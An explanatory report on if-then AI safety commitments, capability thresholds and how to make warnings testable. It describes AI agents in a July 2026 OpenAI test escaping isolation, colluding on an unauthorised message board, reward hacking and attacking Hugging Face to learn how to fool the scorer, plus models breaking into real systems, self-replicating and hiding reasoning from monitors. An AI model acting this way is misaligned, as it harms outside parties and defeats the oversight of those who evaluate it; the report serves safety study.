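# Tying AI Safety Warnings to Capability Thresholds, Safety Standards and Required Action

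## What it means to tie a warning to a threshold and an action

In AI governance, an if-then commitment is a promise by a developer or government that a stated safeguard or action will follow if an AI model turns out to have a stated capability. AI companies began publishing such promises in 2023. By November 2025, at least twelve had published or announced safety frameworks along these lines, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), part of a series of scientific reviews that governments set up in 2023. The promises respond to a practical problem. Many researchers and some heads of AI companies warn that advanced AI could do enormous harm, but nobody can work out from a warning alone what to watch for or what to do if they see it.

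People can do little with a warning that AI could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction except agree or disagree. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Holden Karnofsky put the same worry as a commitment. If a model can walk a novice through building such a weapon, its developer must make sure that consumers cannot easily get it to do so. People can then ask for a test result. They can also sign the commitment without first agreeing about the future, because it requires little more than testing until a model shows the ability. Someone who thinks such models are decades away gives up little by signing, and someone who expects them next year will get safeguards then if the forecast is right.

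### Models, training and capability tests

A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts through training. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest that any model has reached so far, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model a huge quantity of text and other data and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts a task, and the training process reinforces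 outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct answer in mathematics. Developers then often add software that lets the model browse the web, keep notes and run code.

This matters for a commitment that depends on a capability, because what a model can do can change after pretraining ends. According to the same report, recent gains have come increasingly from later training and from extra computing power when the model is used. A model that fails a test in March may pass it in June with better tools, without being retrained from scratch.

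A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane and colleagues distinguished it from an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model is inclined to use its abilities for harm. Evaluators may ask a model questions about virology, or compare how well novices do a task with and without its help. A low score does not reliably show that the model lacks the capability. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned that a model which lacked an ability in testing might show it in a slightly different setting or after later improvements. They concluded that any decision that depends on a model staying below a capability threshold needs a large safety margin.

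### The seven parts of a commitment

A commitment that someone could carry out, and that others could hold them to, has seven parts. Karnofsky's longer version of the weapons example includes all seven.

| Part | Question it settles | In the weapons example |
|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | What are people afraid of? | An attack with a chemical or biological weapon that does catastrophic damage |
| Capability | What would a model have to be able to do? | Advise a malicious person, interactively, on producing and releasing the weapon |
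| Test | How would anyone find out? | Trials with novices on harmless stand-in tasks, or cheaper sets of questions |
| Threshold | How much is too much? | The person has a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10 percent |
| Safety standard | What must be in place beyond that point? | A determined user reliably fails to get the advice, and terrorists are highly unlikely to get the weights |
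| Required action | What happens if it is not in place? | The developer neither deploys nor stores the model, and probably pauses development as the threshold comes near |
| Checking party | Who confirms all this? | Outside auditors and, in time, regulators |

If nobody has named the harm, a developer can measure a capability carefully and still have no reason to set the threshold at one level rather than another. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update found this gap in many company frameworks, which do not explicitly link capabilities to their effects in the world. If nobody has named the capability, the only possible trigger for action is the harm itself. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, made this point in 2024 against people who wanted regulators to wait for evidence, because the evidence they had in mind for a catastrophe would be the catastrophe itself.

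If a commitment names no test, people have to judge by impression whether it applies, and those with the best-informed impressions work for the developer. The test also needs a threshold, because a score alone doesn't determine what the developer should do. Even a developer with both can be unable to tell how high the risk is, as Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, acknowledged when it announced the third version of its safety policy. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

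If the safety standard is missing, the developer knows that it must do something, but almost any safeguard can pass for enough. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had this gap. It listed capability levels and safeguards but, as Karnofsky noted, the company would decide case by case which safeguards went with which levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from an Anthropic policy where the gap is wider. The passage concerns a group of worrying capabilities for which the exact threshold and the safeguards "are not clear at present". That is candid and may have been the best anyone could do at the time, but so far it commits the company only to further study.

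If the required action is missing, a developer can fall short of its own standard and still release the model without breaking a promise. If the checking party is missing, the developer judges its own work and has a lot of money at stake in the result. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy in 2026. Crossing a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

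### Karnofsky's if-then scheme

Karnofsky's primer was the first full statement of the idea as a general scheme, meant for regulators as much as for companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had set out most of its parts a year earlier with Karnofsky's help. Under the scheme, if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and if necessary the developer delays deployment or development until they are. Karnofsky wanted companies and governments to prepare for dangers that did not yet exist without slowing new technology unnecessarily, so the burdensome measures apply only to models that have the dangerous capability.

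The weapons example starts from the hypothesis that few people know how to make a given biological weapon. One estimate in testimony to the US Congress, which Karnofsky places towards the worried end of expert opinion, was that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from a published genome. An expert might be able to coach a beginner remotely by looking at photographs of the work and correcting mistakes. If a model could do the same, everybody with access to it would have expert help. Karnofsky describes the beginner as someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep experience in the field.

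There are two safeguards because people can get access to a model's dangerous abilities in two ways. Users find "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get round a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who obtains the weights can also undo the refusal training altogether, so a developer that had solved jailbreaks would still have to guard against theft.

Testing is harder. The ideal experiment would give determined novices some basic equipment and the model, give a control group everything except the model, and see who managed to make and release the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes more practical alternatives. Participants might do laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless pathogen. A human expert might play a future model over chat, which would show where beginners most need help. Simple tests that give the model an easier task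 than the real one are the cheapest option, and were the most common in 2024.

A model that does badly on a simple test is unlikely to manage the harder task, but doing well on the test shows little about whether it can. The scheme allows for this by triggering safeguards when tests suggest that the capability is near, before anyone has shown that it is present. Simple tests still become less useful as models improve, so the ambiguity that Anthropic later reported in biology is to be expected.

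Karnofsky meant the scheme for risks of a small number of distinct disasters that people can prevent in advance. Harm that builds up over many minor incidents may be better handled by responding as people notice it. He also did not expect voluntary promises to be enough in the long run.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. A year later, in a post about *responsible scaling policy v3*, he called one assumption behind the early work a mistake. He and others had imagined a single "risk line" that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious danger and late enough for the evidence to win support for global action. He now expects a long stretch in which nobody can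 make a good case that the risk is low or a compelling case that it is high. That weakens the argument for using thresholds to persuade governments more than the argument for having them, since a company can still take precautions when it is unsure, as Anthropic did.

### Origins

Shevlane and colleagues argued for testing models for dangerous capabilities in May 2023. That September METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each developer state what level of capability it could handle safely, and listed five components for such a policy: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Anthropic adopted the first such policy on 19 September and promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind, as recorded in its *Responsible Capability Scaling*. In October, almost a year before Karnofsky's primer, Bengio, Hinton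 and colleagues called on companies to make "if-then" commitments and on governments to adopt policies that take effect automatically at capability milestones. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. In February 2026 Bengio, Clare and colleagues described if-then commitments as a key part of the frameworks that companies publish. They added that outside assessment of compliance was limited, and that the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation or nuclear power.

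### How it differs from a pause, disclosure and liability

An if-then commitment lets development continue until a model reaches a threshold for which the safeguards are not ready, whereas an unconditional pause would stop frontier development now, regardless of test results. The pause that an if-then commitment triggers could still be long. For a model that could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so quickly lead to such a model, METR thought a policy might have to commit the developer to pausing indefinitely because the necessary protections were so far out of reach.

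People who want an immediate pause doubt that there is time to wait for a threshold. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that it would be best to halt AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international agreement. Lifland was replying to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Karnofsky argued in 2024 that mature risk management could take decades to develop, so a halt until it arrives could last decades too. He found it no more sensible to delay regulation for that long while development continued. Much of the disagreement is about whether tests will warn developers early enough to build the safeguards before a model crosses the threshold. METR has never claimed to settle this,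 and in October 2023 it revised its proposal after readers worried that it was presenting conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate, reliable, global pause.

Disclosure rules require a developer to publish information such as its safety framework or its serious incidents. California's SB 53 is one such law, and Anthropic also counts New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice among the measures that require frontier developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. A rule that only requires publication lets the company decide the content, so a developer could comply by publishing a threshold that is far too high and tied to a weak action. Outsiders could still read the promise and notice if the company broke it or quietly rewrote it.

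In 2024, Transformer described a range of opinion on how far governments should go. Some people wanted companies' commitments to stay voluntary, and others wanted governments to write them. Transformer argued that the law should require companies to write their own commitments and keep them. Its reasons were that companies under competitive pressure would ignore unenforced promises, and that nobody yet knew enough about dangerous capabilities to set particular thresholds in law.

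Under liability, a court orders the developer to pay after harm has occurred, and that prospect gives developers a reason to take care beforehand. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues favour it for harms that a developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Liability works less well as a deterrent for the largest harms. Karnofsky compares a catastrophe to Covid-19, which by one estimate he cites had cost the world $13.8 trillion in output by 2024. No AI company could pay damages on that scale, and once a judgment is large enough to bankrupt a company, making it larger adds no deterrence. Courts could still help to enforce a company's safety commitments. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also want governments to hold developers liable when their claims about safety prove false.

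In September 2026, company leaders began to apply the idea to the pace of development. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

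## Restating a warning so that it can be tested

In the September essay in which he proposed slowing down, Amodei also warned about AI agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps, running programs and often using the internet. A group of agents had attacked another company's computers in July. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group that behaved no better could take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked devices under common control) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

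Some security specialists thought this unlikely, and some also complained that they couldn't tell what Amodei was predicting. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) quoted Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who said the more useful question was what "take over" means operationally. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, said people can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how the concept would become reality.

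Both complaints have the same remedy, which is to restate the warning in six steps:

1. Name the harm: who would suffer what, and roughly how much.
2. Trace the steps that lead to it from the present situation.
3. Find the step that AI must newly be able to do. People or ordinary software can often do the rest already.
4. Say what someone would observe, in a test or in the world, if AI could do it.
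5. Give a date or a condition. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, uses a condition when he forecasts new capabilities at given values of a model's error in predicting text.
6. Say what would count against the warning, before the results are in. It isn't enough to wait and see whether the disaster happens, because it may fail to happen precisely because people took the warning seriously.

Tracing the steps matters because a plan with several uncertain steps is less likely to work than any one of them. In *Import AI 467* (2026), Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a test of an agent that spreads from machine to machine. It found a weakness about 80 percent of the time, then exploited it about 53 percent of the time, then copied itself 88 percent of the time. Multiplying these rates shows that the full attack would work about 37 percent of the time. Quoting only the 88 percent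 would make the agent sound far more dangerous. The figures also show where to watch for progress. If the agent exploited the weaknesses it found 90 percent of the time and nothing else changed, the full attack would work about 63 percent of the time. The agent had ready-made tools for the copying step, so anyone who based a warning on these numbers would have to say whether a real attacker would have them too.

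### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Amodei's warning is based largely on one event. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work alone in isolated virtual computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to communicate with one another, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had not planned to release.

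Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days (METR, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

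Within hours the agents had found a general way to get the answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to notice. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they expected, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

OpenAI traced the behaviour to several causes, including reward hacking, which means getting a task's reward in a way the designers did not intend, and the fact that the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", locked away the model's weights and delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs.

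Some outside experts blame the company more than the models. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said in Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that the agents had done exactly what OpenAI trained them to do, in an environment with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called it negligence. The investigators couldn't determine how far that was true, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how well its safeguards worked. But the agents still attacked outsiders, even if OpenAI's training was the cause, and the next group of agents may have had similar training.

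### Two claims in Amodei's warning

Amodei wrote that a group with greater capabilities "but a similar level of *misalignment*" could have caused catastrophic damage. That sentence combines a claim about what agents will be able to do with a claim about what they will do unasked. The date applies only to the claim about capability. Amodei assumes that the agents' behaviour stays roughly as it was in July.

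The claims need separate tests because either could be true without the other. If agents become able to seize large networks but stop attacking things unprompted, the danger comes from criminals or governments who direct them. If they go on misbehaving but can't hold what they seize, developers face more incidents like the one in July. Testable versions might look like this, with numbers that are only illustrative:

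| | Capability | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | By mid-September 2027, a group of agents can seize a large, varied network and hold it against defenders | Over the same period, agents from leading developers go on attacking outside systems that nobody told them to attack |
| Supporting observation | In a sealed test network with ordinary defences, the agents keep a tenth of the devices for 30 days and find their own computing power | In repeated runs of very hard tasks, with an escape route left open, some agent begins an attack and others join |
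| Evidence against | After a serious effort to bring out their abilities, the best models lose the devices within days or run out of computing power | Across many runs at several developers, such attacks almost disappear, including in situations that the developers did not train for |

The capability version drops the word "entire". Misra pointed out in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the internet is a collection of networks with no central switch or single operating system to compromise. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told the same outlet that an attack could be a disaster without reaching the whole internet. The test also requires agents to find their own computing power, because several experts thought the plan would fail at this step. An ordinary botnet costs little to run, but a botnet of AI agents has to run a model somewhere. Rob T. Lee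 of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that this requirement was "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

Some evidence on the capability already exists. Euronews (2026) reported in May that Palisade Research had shown models breaking into computers, copying themselves and using the copies to attack further machines. Palisade had planted security flaws in those computers, so the experiment provides little evidence about well-defended ones. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that a full-size model is far harder to copy across a network than a small worm.

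In October Anthropic published experiments that addressed this objection, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* described them. A very large model, GLM-5.2, had to spread a working AI system across eight simulated devices with weak security. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. GLM-5.2 was too big to fit on the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on them. Small models could do many individual tasks but could not reliably complete the whole sequence. Anthropic had therefore not shown a model spreading itself across cheap consumer hardware.

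Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* quotes Anthropic's forecast that small models would "match this capability level by the end of this year" if they kept improving at their historical rate. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic meant models with 30 billion weights or fewer. This forecast is much easier to test than the September warning, because someone can repeat the experiment on 31 December 2026 with the best small model and see whether it completes the sequence.

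Success would still leave most of Amodei's claim open. When Anthropic ran a small model across 15 cheap television boxes, the boxes together produced well under one word a second. Anthropic expected such a system to take about a day to double at first. If it kept doubling every day without interference, one device would become more than a billion in 30 days. A test network without defenders cannot show whether defenders can clean devices faster than the agents capture them, which is the important unknown.

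A rate is the natural measure for behaviour, but it is harder to get than it looks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a search of roughly 141,000 test runs had found three cases in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems, or about one case in 47,000 runs. But the search missed some runs, and Anthropic later found a fourth case among them, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own hacking tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The problem therefore isn't confined to one company, but these numbers can't show whether it is getting better or worse, because the tests gave models different opportunities to misbehave.

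In the July incident, more than half of the agents on the message board joined the attack, but they were reading one another's messages, so they don't amount to 700 independent cases of misbehaviour. Evaluators need to measure separately how often any agent starts something like this and how many others follow. Testing agents one at a time wouldn't show how many follow. METR has asked for the access that such measurements require. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the ability to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and count similar cases in the training data.

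Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, also keeps the two claims separate in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Cotra judged the agents' behaviour by the scale of their activity, their cooperation, their ambition and their deceptiveness. Separately, Cotra forecast that frontier agents would probably be capable within six months of setting up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. The post also called the incident "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and Cotra added an account of the steps after readers asked how that would happen. The six months end around the end of February 2027. The best way to test the forecast is to let a model attempt such an operation in a controlled setting and see whether a separate team finds it. Searching for real operations would not settle the question, since a successful one would stay hidden.

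### An AI in place of an expert adviser

Karnofsky's weapons example is easier to take through the six steps because he chose it with testing in mind. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed six capabilities that should trigger safeguards. He wanted each to have a believable path to harm, safeguards that would be difficult to build, and a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. Each also had to be a capability that might arrive fairly soon and that he could describe precisely enough to guide a test. Amodei's botnet would easily meet the damage criterion. Karnofsky cites an estimate that NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack, caused $10 billion in damage.

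In the weapons case, the harm is a catastrophic attack, and the new step is expert coaching from a model. Very few people have both the expertise for such an attack and the desire to carry one out, and a model that supplied the expertise would remove that protection.

Company frameworks at the time described this capability loosely. Google's version used the phrase "significantly enabling a non-expert", and one of OpenAI's included "meaningfully improved assistance". Two honest evaluators could disagree about whether the same result was significant. Karnofsky's wording lets them compare the model with a human expert.

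He also proposed what he calls a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For this capability, a model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test could then show that. Karnofsky would have the developer assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it. Evaluators can also design tests that are easier to run, using tasks that a model would have to manage before it could pass the limit eval.

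The warning would be weaker if novices with the model did no better than the control group. It would also be weaker if human experts, playing the model's part over chat, failed to get a beginner through the task, because a model that equals them would then be less dangerous than Karnofsky supposed. Tighter controls on materials, such as made-to-order DNA, could also prevent the harm, however capable the model is.

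Unlike Amodei, Karnofsky gives no date, so the passing of time can't prove him wrong. That matters little for a commitment, because the capability itself triggers the safeguards. All six of his triggers are capabilities, and his safeguards include protection against misaligned behaviour. The same arrangement would work for Amodei's warning. The trigger would be the ability to seize and hold a network, and a developer whose model had that ability would have to show that its agents don't attack things unprompted.

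### The employees' fears

In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarised the report, which cited more than two dozen sources. The employees' two main technical worries were that reinforcement learning can teach models to game their rewards and get round restrictions, and that the most advanced models increasingly conceal their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* quoted one researcher as saying that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

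As a warning, this lacks most of what Amodei and Karnofsky supplied. The employees don't name a particular disaster, a date or a level of capability, and the number of sources doesn't show how widely staff share the fear. They may know more than they can safely tell a reporter. Still, they described problems inside the models that someone with access could measure.

To test the warning about concealed reasoning, evaluators could give a model tasks where they already know what information it relied on, and count how often its explanation leaves that information out. To test the claim about trickery, they could ask models to slip a harmless flaw past reviewers. The researcher's prediction gains support if stronger models succeed more often, even against reviewers with good tools, and loses support if reviewers catch the flaws just as often over several generations of models. Some employees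 also feared that executives would put profits before safety. No test of a model can settle that, but people can watch what a company does when a delay would cost it money.

According to Daily Sabah, some insiders believe the problem is fixable and others want training to stop. Each group could say what rate of concealment, in which model and by what date, would change its mind. Otherwise, they are likely to repeat the same argument when the next model arrives.

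### What people would have promised in 2020

Some critics of AI companies ask what a careful person would have written in an if-then commitment in 2020. Surely, they say, it would have required developers to stop and work out safeguards if a model deceived people or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done such things, or come close. The critics argue that the reasons for stopping would have been just as good without a signed commitment. They also think near misses are enough, because developers should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, before anyone is certain. Since nobody knows which safeguards would be adequate, they conclude that companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the safeguards and the companies have put them in place.

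The premise about what models now do has good support, some of it from the companies. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were not capable of significant deception, manipulation, cheating or cyberattacks, and he says the picture today is totally different. Development also continued as warning signs appeared. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* reported "early warning" signs of rapid progress in biology and cybersecurity, though Anthropic judged its models still short of the level that would substantially raise national security risks.

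The premise about 2020 is weaker. People who reconstruct an old promise know what has happened since and can easily pick signs that have now appeared. Dated documents and decisions are better evidence, and they don't all support the critics. OpenAI released its GPT-2 text generator in stages in 2019 because it was concerned about misuse. As The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts, OpenAI later opened GPT-3 to outside developers and launched ChatGPT to the public. A promise to stop once machines could write convincing text would have stopped development at a point that few people now regard as dangerous.

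The usual reply to the critics is that the early signs were poor proxies for danger. OpenAI gives another example in its account of the July incident: a game-playing agent from about a decade ago that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing a boat race. This was plainly misaligned behaviour, but it hurt nobody. It also came before 2020, so a developer who promised in 2020 to stop at the first misaligned behaviour would already have been in breach when making the promise.

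But the reply also implies a prediction. If cheating on tasks is a poor sign of danger, it shouldn't develop into anything much worse as models improve. OpenAI found that it did. Complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, and attempts to cheat were a primary driver of the attack. The reply is therefore convincing against a promise to stop at any cheating, but much less so against a promise that specifies a degree, such as agents breaking into outside companies without instructions. Anyone who dismisses the old signs should also say which sign would be good enough now. Otherwise, they can dismiss each new sign as soon as a model shows it.

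The critics' remedy is also incomplete, because "until safety researchers agree" doesn't specify a test, a group of researchers or a level of agreement, so nobody could tell when the pause should end. The incident is a strong reason for tougher conditions on further development, but it doesn't by itself show that the condition should be consensus.

### The charge of hype

Many people suspect that these warnings are advertising, because calling a product dangerously powerful also promotes it as powerful. The timing of Amodei's essay encouraged this suspicion. Less than two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to go public soon, in offerings that might set records. After Anthropic's October experiments, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor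 exaggeration", according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*.

There is also evidence that the warnings are sincere. In a post quoted in NDTV's *'AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months'*, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI really do believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that they sound more frightened in private. "This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon added. The technology writer Alberto considers Amodei mostly honest and notes that he was calling for safety regulation long before he could impose it. A commercial interest doesn't prove that someone is lying, but sincere people can be wrong. Neither the share sale nor the private fear shows whether agents could hold a botnet together.

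If a warning has a date and evidence could refute it, people can check it without knowing its author's motives. This only partly answers the charge. Amodei's 6 to 12 months run from about March to September 2027, and Anthropic's shares were already trading by late November 2026. If the warning helped sell them, the company would benefit before anyone could show that the warning was wrong. The wording also protects him, because he wrote that it was his "worry" that such a group "could be capable" of a takeover. If September 2027 passes without one, he can fairly say that he never predicted it. He would risk more by endorsing a version with numbers and letting outsiders test it.

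Sceptics could take a similar risk by saying what evidence would change their minds. Martin reasonably objected that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make". Stronger evidence might be a small model that spreads through a network with its normal defences switched on, or one that survives a month of attempts to remove it. If a sceptic treats every demonstration as marketing, the charge of hype becomes as hard to refute as a very vague warning. Anthropic's forecast about small models falls due first, on 31 December 2026. If no model of that size can complete the sequence by then, the forecast will have failed, regardless of the company's motives.

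## Choosing what to measure

Anthropic's forecast about small models is easy to check because the experiment behind it supplies the measurement. Most warnings come without a measurement, so anyone who wants to turn them into commitments has to choose one. In late 2026, two of the industry's most senior scientists publicly disagreed about what to choose. In November, Jakub Pachocki proposed in an essay on OpenAI's website that developers agree on limits based partly on how well their models predict text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the measure was useful for research but flawed as the basis for a limit.

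Developers have five main options for what to measure. They can test directly for a dangerous skill, or combine results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one capability index. They can measure training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, or log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. They can also track how much AI research is done by AI.

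A good trigger would rise with the danger, give a result before harm occurs, mean the same thing at every developer and be hard to manipulate. None of the five does well on all four criteria.

| Measure | Does it track danger? | Does the result come early enough? | Can developers compare results? | Is it hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct test of a skill | Closely, for that skill only | Only once there is a model to test | Poorly, unless they share a test | Partly; a half-hearted test gives a low score |
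| Capability index | Loosely, through general ability | After training, often before release | Fairly well, with the same benchmarks and settings | Fairly; a lower score usually means a worse product |
| Training compute | Weakly, and less as methods improve | Yes, before training starts | Fairly well | No; better methods get more from each operation |
| Log-perplexity | Loosely, and it misses reinforcement learning | Yes, before reinforcement learning starts | Only on the same text, with a correction for how each model divides it | No; a worse figure costs the developer little |
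| AI's share of AI research | Closely for runaway AI development, hardly at all for other harms | While the change is happening | Poorly so far | No; the developer classifies its own work |

### Direct tests

A direct test, such as the kind of trial with novices that Karnofsky described, comes closest to the harm that people fear. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this a "threat simulation". Its result bears directly on the warning, whereas every other measure requires an argument that a given score implies a given danger.

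Direct tests cover only the dangers that somebody thought of, and showing that a model lacks a skill is becoming harder. METR estimates how long a programming task a model can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few tasks left that could show its limit. If Anthropic had promised to act when a model could do 24-hour tasks, nobody could have said whether it had to act.

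*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that company frameworks need tests that models fail, because developers justify releasing a model partly by arguing that its risk is below some level. The post suggests using problems that nobody has solved yet. These would provide some harder tests, but a model's failure to prove a theorem is little evidence about whether it can coach a novice in a laboratory.

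Another problem with tests of behaviour is that a model may recognise them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with a strong habit of "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, surprisingly respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, even though the rates differed. The tests are therefore good enough for choosing between two models, but less useful for a commitment that depends on a particular rate, such as one addressing Amodei's worry that agents will keep attacking outside systems.

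### Capability indices

Instead of testing one skill, evaluators can estimate general ability. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains, it uses item response theory, a technique that places test-takers and tests on one scale. In its standard form, the theory predicts a score like this:

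expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The method estimates all these numbers together from the available results, so a model does not have to be tested on every benchmark. When a benchmark becomes too easy for models, evaluators can add a harder one and keep the same scale.

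An index captures gains from every stage of training. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with more use of reinforcement learning.

An index score of 149 or 180 doesn't correspond to any particular harm. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in virology ability. Developers also have to agree on how to run the tests. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, and its December figures put Claude Fable 5.2 at 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's essay. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's model in its public one, so some of the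 three-point gap may come from the settings.

### Training compute

Developers plan training compute before training starts, so it gives the most notice of the five measures. It is also a simple count of operations. According to 机器之心, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a cut-off of 10^26 operations to decide which models count as frontier models and trigger safety duties.

In December Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer. Some of them had advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic didn't say which models it meant. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0 fall below the cut-off, while the Mythos and Fable models and probably Opus 5.5 exceed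 it. If Nesov is right, the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models presumably fall below it too. A trigger at 10^26 would then apply to Anthropic's largest models and miss most of the rest.

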